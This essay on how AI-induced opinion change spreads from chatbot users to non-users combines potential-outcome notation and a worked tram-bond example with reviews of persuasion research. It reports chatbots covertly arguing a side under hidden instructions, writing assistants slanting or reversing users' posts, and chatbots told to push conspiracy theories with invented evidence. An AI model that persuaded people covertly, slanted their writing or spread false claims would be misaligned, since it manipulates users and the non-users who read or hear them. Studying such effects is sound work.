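# Spillover of AI-induced opinion change to non-users through social networks

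## How AI influence reaches people who never used the system

An AI chatbot can change the opinions of its users. They talk to friends, write to colleagues and teach students, so some of the change reaches people who have never used the chatbot. Statisticians and social scientists call this indirect effect a spillover. Vaccination is a standard example, because it protects the children who receive it and, by slowing the spread of disease, also protects unvaccinated children nearby. Spillover matters for measuring how far an AI system moves public opinion. It also matters for training a system not to move public opinion, because the conversations and ratings that developers collect come only from users.

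NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described American voters who were asking AI to research their ballots and even to help pick candidates. Suppose a voter named Maria spends an evening asking a chatbot about a bond to pay for a tram line, which her town will soon vote on. Her support for the bond rises from 40 to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. That weekend, she argues for the tram to three friends who have never used a chatbot and who all start at 40. They argue back, and by the end of the evening Maria has slipped to 56, while her friends have moved to 46, 44 and 42. Suppose also that without the chatbot, all four would have stayed at 40.

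### Users, non-users and four kinds of effect

A user is a person who interacts directly with the AI system. A non-user never interacts with it but may hear from people who do. An opinion here means an attitude on one question, measured on a numerical scale.

In a population of $N$ people, let $z_i = 1$ if person $i$ uses the system and $z_i = 0$ if not, and let $z$ be the list of all $N$ values. In potential-outcome notation, $Y_i(z)$ is the opinion person $i$ would hold if the pattern of use were $z$. Each person has one potential opinion for every possible pattern, and an effect on that person is the difference between two of these opinions. Only one pattern occurs, so researchers have to estimate the opinions people would hold under the others.

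The simplest notation, $Y_i(z_i)$, assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This assumption fails for Maria's friends. The first friend's opinion goes from 40 to 46 when Maria's entry in the list changes from 0 to 1, even though the friend's own entry stays at 0. This effect of one participant's treatment on another participant's outcome is called interference.

The push is the change the system itself causes in a user's opinion, before other people respond. Maria's push is 20 points.

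The direct effect is the effect on a person of that person's own use of the system, with everyone else's use held fixed. With $z_{-i}$ for the use of everybody except person $i$, it is

$$Y_i(1, z_{-i}) - Y_i(0, z_{-i}).$$

For Maria, the direct effect is 56 − 40 = 16 points. This is four points less than the push because her use of the system also led her friends to object, which pulled her partway back. If her friends had encouraged her instead, the direct effect could have been larger than the push. A survey right after the chat therefore measures something close to the push, while a survey some weeks later measures something closer to the direct effect.

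Spillover is the effect on a person of other people's use of the system:

$$Y_i(z_i, z_{-i}) - Y_i(z_i, 0).$$

The three friends have spillovers of 6, 4 and 2 points. Users can receive spillover too. If one of the friends had also consulted the chatbot, part of Maria's final opinion would have come from that friend's use.

The total effect is the difference in average opinion between a population where the system is in use and the same population without it:

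$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(z) - Y_i(0)\right].$$

In Maria's group it is (16 + 6 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 7 points. Each person's term splits exactly into a direct effect and a spillover:

$$Y_i(z) - Y_i(0) = \left[Y_i(z_i, z_{-i}) - Y_i(0, z_{-i})\right] + \left[Y_i(0, z_{-i}) - Y_i(0, 0)\right].$$

For a non-user, the first bracket is zero, so the whole effect is spillover. An analyst who measured Maria's opinion correctly but assumed that her friends' opinions had not changed would report 16 / 4 = 4 points, a little over half the true figure.

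The effects depend heavily on the baseline $Y_i(0)$, which describes the same town without the chatbot, where people still think about trams. If Maria would otherwise have read the local paper and reached 50 on her own, her direct effect is only 6 points, and her friends would have heard some of what she told them anyway.

### Three routes from user to non-user

AI influence most obviously reaches non-users through conversation. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how this might begin. It defines belief offloading as relying on an outside source, here an AI system, to form, maintain or revise a belief. It sets three conditions: the person adopts the belief because of what the system wrote, reasons from it or acts on it, and continues to do so over time. People often reason and act in front of others. In one of the paper's examples, a citizen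 asks an AI whether a public policy is justified, accepts its premises, uses its framing when discussing the issue with others, and eventually helps to shift what the group believes. In another, a philosophy student repeats arguments that an AI structured for her, and her peers take them to be her own. Listeners who don't know that an argument came from an AI cannot discount it for that reason.

These are thought experiments, and the paper reports no data. Guingrich and colleagues leave open how such beliefs spread through social networks and whether they spread differently from beliefs that people get from each other. There is some evidence that people consult chatbots for information to use in conversations with others. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, about 8% reported using chatbots to gather information to win an argument, and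 about 24% to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone.

AI can also influence non-users through text it helps write. Guingrich and colleagues imagine a user who wants to raise a problem with a romantic partner and asks a chatbot for help with the wording. The chatbot helps, but also suggests that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. They focus on the effect on the user, but the partner who receives the message may never have used a chatbot. If the draft expresses a stronger view than the user holds and she sends it unedited, it can change her partner's opinion without changing her own. The definition of spillover covers this case because it compares patterns of use, regardless of the user's opinion. A method that calculates spillover from changes in users' opinions would miss it.

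Habits of speech or method can also spread by imitation. In another example from the same paper, a student learns a difficult theory from an AI and brings its way of laying out the problem to a study group. Over time the group converges on AI-guided explanations and explores less, without anyone having argued for anything. An opinion survey would detect this only once the habit changed people's answers. That might happen in Maria's town if residents learned from one another to judge public projects by cost per passenger rather than by which neighbourhoods they connect.

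Most people who use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, currently use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Guingrich and colleagues point out that an update to one of these could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A non-user might then hear the same argument for a tram line from a friend, a colleague and a letter to the local paper, and reasonably assume that the three reached it independently when it came from a single source.

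### The two-step flow

The idea that media reach many people second-hand is about eighty years old. For *The People's Choice*, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (1948) interviewed a panel of 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month during the 1940 presidential campaign. The voters mentioned political discussion with other people more often than radio or print. The book proposed that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to less attentive people, a process that became known as the two-step flow. In *Personal Influence*, Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955) looked for such leaders among some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, asking about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found leaders at every social level, but those consulted about fashion were not necessarily consulted about politics. Both studies relied heavily on people's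 own reports of what influenced them, which are weak evidence of cause. Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2018) later tested the second step in an experiment with partisan television. Chatbots also change the first step. Anyone in Erie County could buy the newspaper a neighbour quoted, but a chatbot user's friends cannot look up what it told the user unless the user shows them.

### How many people are on each side

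OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide, in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *微软报告* ("Microsoft report") that Microsoft's second-quarter figure was 18.8%, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and an average of 16.2% across the global South. By Microsoft's measure, more than four in five people of working age do not use any AI system.

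In the United States the two groups are closer in size. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports a February survey in which 51% of adults did not use chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less, and 24% used them every day. Microsoft's estimate of the share of users is lower, at 33.0% of the working-age population. The two sources use different methods and cover different populations, and their estimates of the share of non-users range from about half to two thirds.

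Political use is much rarer. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for, based on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. Much of the gap between the surveys probably exists because the AP-NORC question included people who only planned to use AI. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did.

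*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives Pew's breakdown of what those users did. Of that 8%, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These percentages come from only 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. Still, the 71% figure suggests that many of these chats start from something another person said or wrote, and users could easily pass the chatbot's answer back through the same channels.

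By Pew's figure, 8% of adults had asked a chatbot about the election and 92% had not, so even a small spillover adds up. If the direct effect on the 8% were 16 points, as it was for Maria, an average spillover of only 1.4 points on the other 92% would produce the same total change. The actual spillover has to be measured, and there is some reason to doubt that it comes close to that size. Election use was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, and since people tend to have friends their own age, many non-users may know few users or none.

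Surveys make the line between users and non-users look clearer than it is. Eddy (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who has never opened a chatbot has very likely read text that a language model wrote at the top of a results page. That person is a non-user of the chatbot but a user of the search summary. This distinction works well enough if different models write the chatbot's answers and the summaries, but if one model writes both, a survey question about chatbots will count as unexposed many people whom that model reaches directly.

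### What a penalty computed from users leaves out

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement: an algorithm adjusts the system to raise a numerical score, the reward. If the reward covers only the task, the system gains nothing by leaving other things alone. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room loses none for knocking over a vase on the way. A side-effect penalty is a term subtracted from the reward for changes the system causes outside its task. Its general form is

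$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda D,$$

where $D$ measures the change and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of each unit of it. With $\lambda$ too low the system ignores the penalty. With $\lambda$ too high it avoids doing anything useful, because nearly every useful action changes something. Designs differ mainly in how they measure $D$ and in what they compare the outcome against.

For a chatbot, $D$ could be the number of scale points by which opinions move. Suppose raters give 10 points to a confident, one-sided answer about the tram bond and 4 points to a balanced answer that would leave everybody at 40. Set $\lambda$ at 0.25. If the developer has data on Maria alone, $D$ is 16 and the one-sided answer scores 10 − 4 = 6, so training favours it. With the three friends included, $D$ is 28, the score drops to 3, and the balanced answer wins. (Whether a developer ought to charge the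 system for every one of those points is a separate matter, since some of them may come from Maria passing on accurate information.)

A developer can store users' conversations, collect their ratings and send them follow-up surveys, but it has no record of their friends who never open the product.

The developer also cannot fix the omission by raising $\lambda$. Multiplying it by 28/16 gives the right penalty for Maria, but it penalizes the system too much for persuading someone who tells nobody, and too little, perhaps far too little, for persuading a teacher with thirty pupils. If a user sends a slanted draft without believing it, her own opinion contributes nothing to $D$, so no value of $\lambda$ will make the penalty include the draft's effect on its readers.

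## Measuring how the system changes its users and what they write

Maria's 20-point push was an assumption. Researchers measure this kind of effect with randomized trials, assigning people by chance to different versions of a chatbot and then comparing the groups' average opinions. These trials miss users who send a slanted draft without believing it. A second method, the text audit, covers that case by comparing what people wrote with what the AI turned it into.

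### One conversation with a chatbot that tries to persuade

Most trials so far are survey experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss an assigned political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and ask for their opinion just before and just after. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants' agreement with the chatbot's side rose by 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt raised agreement by an estimated 15.9 points overall.

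Factual claims seem to explain much of the persuasion. Prompts that told the model to supply facts and evidence were more persuasive than prompts built on storytelling or moral appeals, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to emphasize information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

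Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to shift. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, probably because voters had heard much less about it. In the study's Canadian experiment, talking to a chatbot that favoured Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points if the chatbot had instructions to avoid facts.

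Much of this change fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. For the American voters, Vargiu and Nai put the remaining share at roughly one third in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). If users mention a topic to friends within days of the chat, the users' opinions will have shifted more at that point than a survey a month later would suggest.

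Newer models are even more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems reliably outperformed professional canvassers and world championship debaters. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when it had to reply at human speed and length. A user who repeats a chatbot's argument to friends has the same limits, so the friends probably hear a weaker version of it.

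All these experiments guarantee that the persuasive conversation takes place. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in Lin and colleagues' trials even knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that guarantee. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and enrolled 4,423 of them on a chatbot platform of their own, with web search, voice and file upload. After four weeks, in which participants got used to the platform, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms:

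- In the covert arm (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions attached.
- In the control arm (1,106 people), participants used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- In the single-conversation arm (632 people), participants used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside the final survey.

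In the hidden instruction, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to wait for an opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. They chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and everyday talk about money offers many openings. They also paid participants for every week with at least ten conversations.

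The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert arm. After five weeks, two thirds of the people in that arm had not encountered the topic. The researchers then gave everyone in the trial an economics story in their daily digest and a menu of suggested economic questions, which nearly doubled the number of people exposed. By the end, 40% had still not encountered it.

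Attitudes in the covert arm moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued (a standard deviation is the typical distance of answers from the average). The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale, or about 1 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 12 points are not far from the 15.2 that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who disagreed at the start, so these participants were about as persuadable as those in earlier experiments once they had a persuasive conversation.

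Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot proposal. The overt conversation moved 21% of the vote, while covert persuasion moved 1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The tenfold gap is between slightly different quantities. The survey right after the overt conversation measured something close to the push, while the covert estimate, from the end of eight weeks, is closer to a direct effect. The trial also had no arm without a chatbot, so the 0.034 measures only the effect of adding the hidden instruction. That estimate is useful to a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but it doesn't capture the total effect of using a chatbot on opinion.

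The 0.034 figure is also not a shift in the group's average opinion. The chatbot was instructed to argue against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, so most of the movement cancelled out. If a company pushed everyone in one direction, the movement would not cancel out this way.

### Share exposed times effect per exposed person

The average push in a group depends on how many people the persuasion reaches and how far it moves each of them:

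$$\text{average push} = \text{share exposed} \times \text{effect per exposed person}.$$

In the trial, the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than the 60% who saw any mention of basic income, partly because some mentions did not clearly argue that side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations per exposed person, which is the published figure (interval 0.000 to 0.136). The division assumes the instruction had no effect on people with whom the chatbot never argued its side, which is plausible because the arms were otherwise identical.

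In the overt conversation, everyone was exposed and the effect per person was 0.36. Differences in exposure therefore explain only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The other factor of about five comes from the effect per person, and would have remained if the chatbot had reached everyone.

The same formula gives a rough ceiling for a whole population. Pew found that 8% of US adults asked chatbots about the midterms. If each of them had a conversation as persuasive as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments (9.4 points out of 100), the average shift across all adults would be 0.08 × 9.4, or about 0.75 points, before any spillover to non-users. The real figure is presumably lower, since ordinary chatbots are not instructed to persuade voters.

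### Why more exposure did not bring more change

Some participants talked about money and work far more than others. Velez and colleagues reran each person's pre-trial conversations with the chatbot instructed to persuade, to predict how often it would have an opportunity to do so. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

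One likely reason is that each mention was brief. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt chat. If persuasion depends on the number of relevant facts, a brief aside in an answer about household budgets has little persuasive effect, and a second aside the following week may only repeat the first.

The effect also seems to fade with time. Among participants who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. With openings up to seven days before the survey, it was 0.087. These groups depend on what participants chose to talk about, so the comparison is not randomized. But an earlier randomized test on the same platform also found fading. For nine days in July, the researchers gave a random half of the participants a chatbot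 that defended social media whenever the subject came up, and paid everyone to discuss it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

If these numbers are accurate, three factors of roughly two explain the tenfold gap. Half of the covert arm never heard the argument, half of the effect had faded by the final survey, and even before fading, an aside was only about two fifths as persuasive as a full conversation.

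People who bring up the economy often may also have firmer views about it. And the trial was too small to rule out that more exposure changed opinions slightly more. If every persuasive conversation had changed opinions by the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, which is well within the margin of error.

People in the covert arm rated the platform as more biased than people in the control arm did, and were less willing to recommend it to a friend. Both differences were a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. A company could make its assistant argue more forcefully, but that would be easier to catch. The result might differ for a model trained to persuade, or for people who have relied on the same assistant for years. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small,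 so there is no estimate of how long it lasted.

### Signatures without a change of mind

Opinion surveys can also miss what users do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the first of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral one. In the second, it raised signing by 19.7 points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

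The versions of the chatbot that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but other results also support a distinction between changing opinions and gaining signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for raising support and the worst for gaining signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

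Suppose Maria had already favoured the tram bond, and the chatbot persuaded her to sign a public petition for it. The chatbot would not have moved her on the opinion scale, but her neighbours might see her name on the petition, and it would stay there after her enthusiasm faded. As in the other survey experiments, the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, so the percentages describe what happens once somebody is talking to it.

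### Scoring posts before and after AI editing

Researchers can audit how language models change text without recruiting participants. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. They told the models to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar writing feature for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026.

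To score a text, the researchers used five embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Each one compared the text with the average of human posts in favour of the topic and the average of those against it. The result was a number between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and the final score was an average of the five, with more weight on the more accurate ones. If the original scores $x$ and the edited version scores $y$, the bias of the edit is

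$$\beta = y - x.$$

One user wrote, with some irony, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. The post's score rose from 0.70 to 0.97 after a small Llama model rewrote it as a proud declaration.

The score measures how confidently the classifiers assign a side, which is not exactly how strong the opinion is. An edit that only made posts clearer would raise the scores of posts in favour and lower those of posts against. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore used balanced samples, in which these changes would tend to cancel, and still found shifts in one direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". With a few exceptions, the other models showed a similar pattern.

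These averages leave out edits that reversed the author's position, on the grounds that few users would post them. Such reversals were common for some topics and models. For Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the percentages of edited posts that changed sides were:

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
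|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

In one case a model turned a sarcastic post with the hashtag "climatechangehoax" into an earnest call for climate action. The classifiers labeled about 87% of human posts correctly, so some of the other reversals are probably scoring errors, but random errors would not be so heavily in one direction.

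Asking a model for its opinion is an imperfect substitute for measuring the bias of its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the two. The models' answers about atheism, for example, were positive, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

The audit does not show how many people would accept these edits or whether readers would change their minds. The paper then models how such a bias might spread through a network.

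### Grok's explanations of other people's posts

AI also changes how people read. On the social network X, a button labelled "Explain this post" lets users ask the chatbot Grok for background on someone else's post. X has published Grok's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature. They chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and requested five explanations of each. Every explanation contained three claims, and another language model sorted all 1,170 claims by stance.

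For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (interval 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to oppose a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (interval 1 to 8).

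Removing X's four guidelines one at a time showed that most of the bias came from the guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it added 20 points to the gap in support, and without it neither gap was statistically significant. So one guideline, which X could change at any time, was enough to bias the explanations.

The posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, so the numbers may not hold for X as a whole. Someone who presses the button is also a user of Grok, so the audit measures the slant of what users read. Measuring how much that slant changes their opinions would still require a trial.

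### Which measurement suits which route

A trial is the better way to measure influence that spreads through conversation, because what users argue to friends depends largely on what they have come to believe. Researchers should run the trial under ordinary conditions or multiply its result by a realistic estimate of the share of people exposed. They should also record actions such as signing and sharing.

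An audit is better for text that AI helps write, because it detects slant in a draft even when the sender never believed what it says, and it can be repeated cheaply whenever the developer updates the model. Velez and colleagues suggest audits for covert persuasion too, since a hidden instruction can only have an effect if it shows up in the chatbot's answers.

A bias of 0.2 on the text scale is not the same as a 20-point change in opinion, and the two cannot be added together until someone has measured how readers respond to the text. Hackenburg and colleagues partly measured this in their 2025 experiments, where some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o without chatting. The message moved their opinions by 6.1 points, about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Non-users who receive AI-written text are in much the same position as those readers, although a lightly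 edited post is likely to persuade less than a message written to persuade.

Neither instrument would detect a study group gradually adopting an AI's way of laying out a problem. To detect that, researchers need samples of what users write on their own after talking to a model, such as the mock social media posts that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) collected in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

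## Measuring what users pass on to others

A change in a user's opinion spreads to another person only if the user says or writes something and the other person hears or reads it and changes their own mind. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and some of the best evidence comes from studies that used television news, newspaper articles and puzzles rather than chatbots.

### Whether users speak up

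Costello and colleagues tested the link between what users believe and what they are willing to publish. They recruited 1,272 US adults, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, wrote a social media post about it, and rated how likely they would be to share the post. Participants then talked to one of four chatbots, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards, participants wrote and rated a second post. For ethical reasons, they did not publish either post.

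With three of the four chatbots, belief moved by roughly similar amounts in both directions: between 16 and 23 points on a 0 to 100 scale when the chatbot argued for the theory, and between 17 and 25 when it argued against. The posts changed much less evenly. The researchers counted participants as willing to post in favour if their post supported the theory and they rated their chance of sharing it above 50 out of 100. After conversations against the theory, the share willing to post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations in favour of the theory had smaller effects on posts:

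| Chatbot told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) | False claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 | 3.6 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's came close. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, which explains its negative numbers. In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, arguments against the theories still shifted posts about three times as much as arguments in favour.

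Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. The gap was just as large among participants whose belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side, which supports this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that spending ten minutes on a conspiracy theory makes people warier of posting about it, whichever side the chatbot takes. The experiment could not rule this out because it had no group that wrote two posts without a persuasive conversation in between. If this effect alone lowered the share willing to post in favour by 7.5 points, arguments against the theory would have lowered the share by about 16 points, and Claude's arguments in favour would have raised it by about 16. Earlier experiments found that people who chat with an AI about something unrelated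 hardly change their beliefs, but did not establish whether the same is true of what they post.

An analyst can't assume that users pass on a fixed fraction of every change in their opinions. The correlation between a participant's change in belief and their change in posting was only 0.41 when the chatbot argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, too, the chatbots that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

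Conspiracy theories are probably an extreme case. Few people in Maria's town would be embarrassed to support a tram line, so she might pass on much more of what the chatbot told her. The experiment also measured only public posts, and people may tell a close friend things they would never post.

### What readers take from AI-assisted text

Users seem much less cautious about text that AI writes for them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph giving their opinion on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were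 minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

The researchers then showed both versions to 10,017 other people without mentioning AI. With AI help, the same writers seemed more politically extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points), and their paragraphs seemed more informative (by 23.4 points). Another 802 readers played a trust game in which they could give part of a 20-pence stake to the writer of a paragraph. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average.

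Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers that it tends to do this, they edited no more often and liked the AI versions no less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either. The researchers had more success when they trained a model to predict how extreme readers would find a text and used it to pick the most faithful of several drafts. This cut the added extremeness by 54.6%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A developer who trained a writing assistant only on users' preferences would therefore have some incentive to leave the distortion in.

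The fifth experiment directly tested whether a user's text changes readers' opinions. Each of 7,996 readers gave their opinion on five proposals before and after reading one paragraph for each. Two of the paragraphs were AI-assisted, two were entirely human, and one was a control on an unrelated topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses. On a 0 to 100 scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was no detectable difference where it had changed little.

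The study used only the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least, so the 1.41 points is not an average for ordinary AI-assisted writing. It also did not assign the amount of distortion at random. AI changes weak writing the most, so some of the 2.87 points may come from unpersuasive human paragraphs in the high-distortion group. This makes it harder to say that the distortion itself persuades people, but it matters less for measuring spillover, because readers of a poor writer's letter receive a more persuasive text either way.

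An effect of one or two points per reader is small, but it adds up when a text has many readers. Suppose Maria writes to the local paper in favour of the tram with AI help, and 1,000 non-users read her letter as attentively as the participants read their paragraphs. If the AI's help adds 1.41 points per reader, it adds 1,410 points in total, compared with a direct effect of 16 points on Maria. If she would never have written the letter without the AI, the spillover is the letter's whole effect on its readers.

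These 1,410 points shift the town's average opinion only if other letters do not offset them. The AI made paragraphs more persuasive in whatever direction the writer had chosen, so if as many opponents of the tram write with AI help, the extra persuasion roughly cancels out. The average moves if one side uses AI more than the other, or if the model slants its drafts towards one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such a slant when they audited AI edits.

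### What listeners take from a discussion

In *No Need to Watch*, Druckman, Levendusky and McLain tested whether partisan television affects people who don't watch it but talk to its viewers. Unlike readers of a letter, these people can answer back. Partisan channels have small audiences, so they would have limited influence on public opinion if they affected only their viewers.

In the experiment, which had 575 participants, watching partisan news moved opinions by 0.88 points on a 7-point scale. Non-viewers who discussed the issue in a group from their own party that included viewers moved by 1.74 points. In groups that mixed the two parties, non-viewers moved by 0.42 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts are about 15, 29 and 7 points.

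In same-party groups, people who had only talked to viewers moved about twice as far as people who had only watched. In mixed groups, they moved about half as far as those who had only watched. For comparison, Maria's friends moved on average one fifth as far as the chatbot had moved her.

The experiment had no discussion group made up only of people who had not watched the news. Like-minded people often become more extreme just by talking to each other, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Some of the 1.74 points may therefore come from the discussion itself rather than from the news.

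To isolate the spillover, the researchers would have needed a same-party group that discussed the issue when none of its members had watched the programme. If discussion alone would have moved such a group by 1 point, the spillover from the news would be 1.74 − 1 = 0.74 points. In mixed groups, discussion could have the opposite effect, because people who hear from the other party might move back towards the middle. If discussion alone would have moved them by −0.3 points, the spillover would be 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72 points. With these invented but reasonable baselines, the news has almost the same spillover in both kinds of group, and the large difference in their total movement comes from whether people talked only with their own party or with both.

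The same problem arises with chatbots. People who discuss politics with a chatbot user might have become more extreme even if the user had nothing from the chatbot to pass on.

Druckman and colleagues also guaranteed that a discussion took place, but in ordinary life many users never mention what a chatbot told them. A covert persuasion trial by Velez and colleagues found a much smaller effect on users once researchers stopped guaranteeing the persuasive conversation, and a similar drop seems likely for users' friends. To estimate spillover in a town, an analyst would need to multiply the effect of a discussion by the share of non-users who have one.

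### What gets lost in retelling

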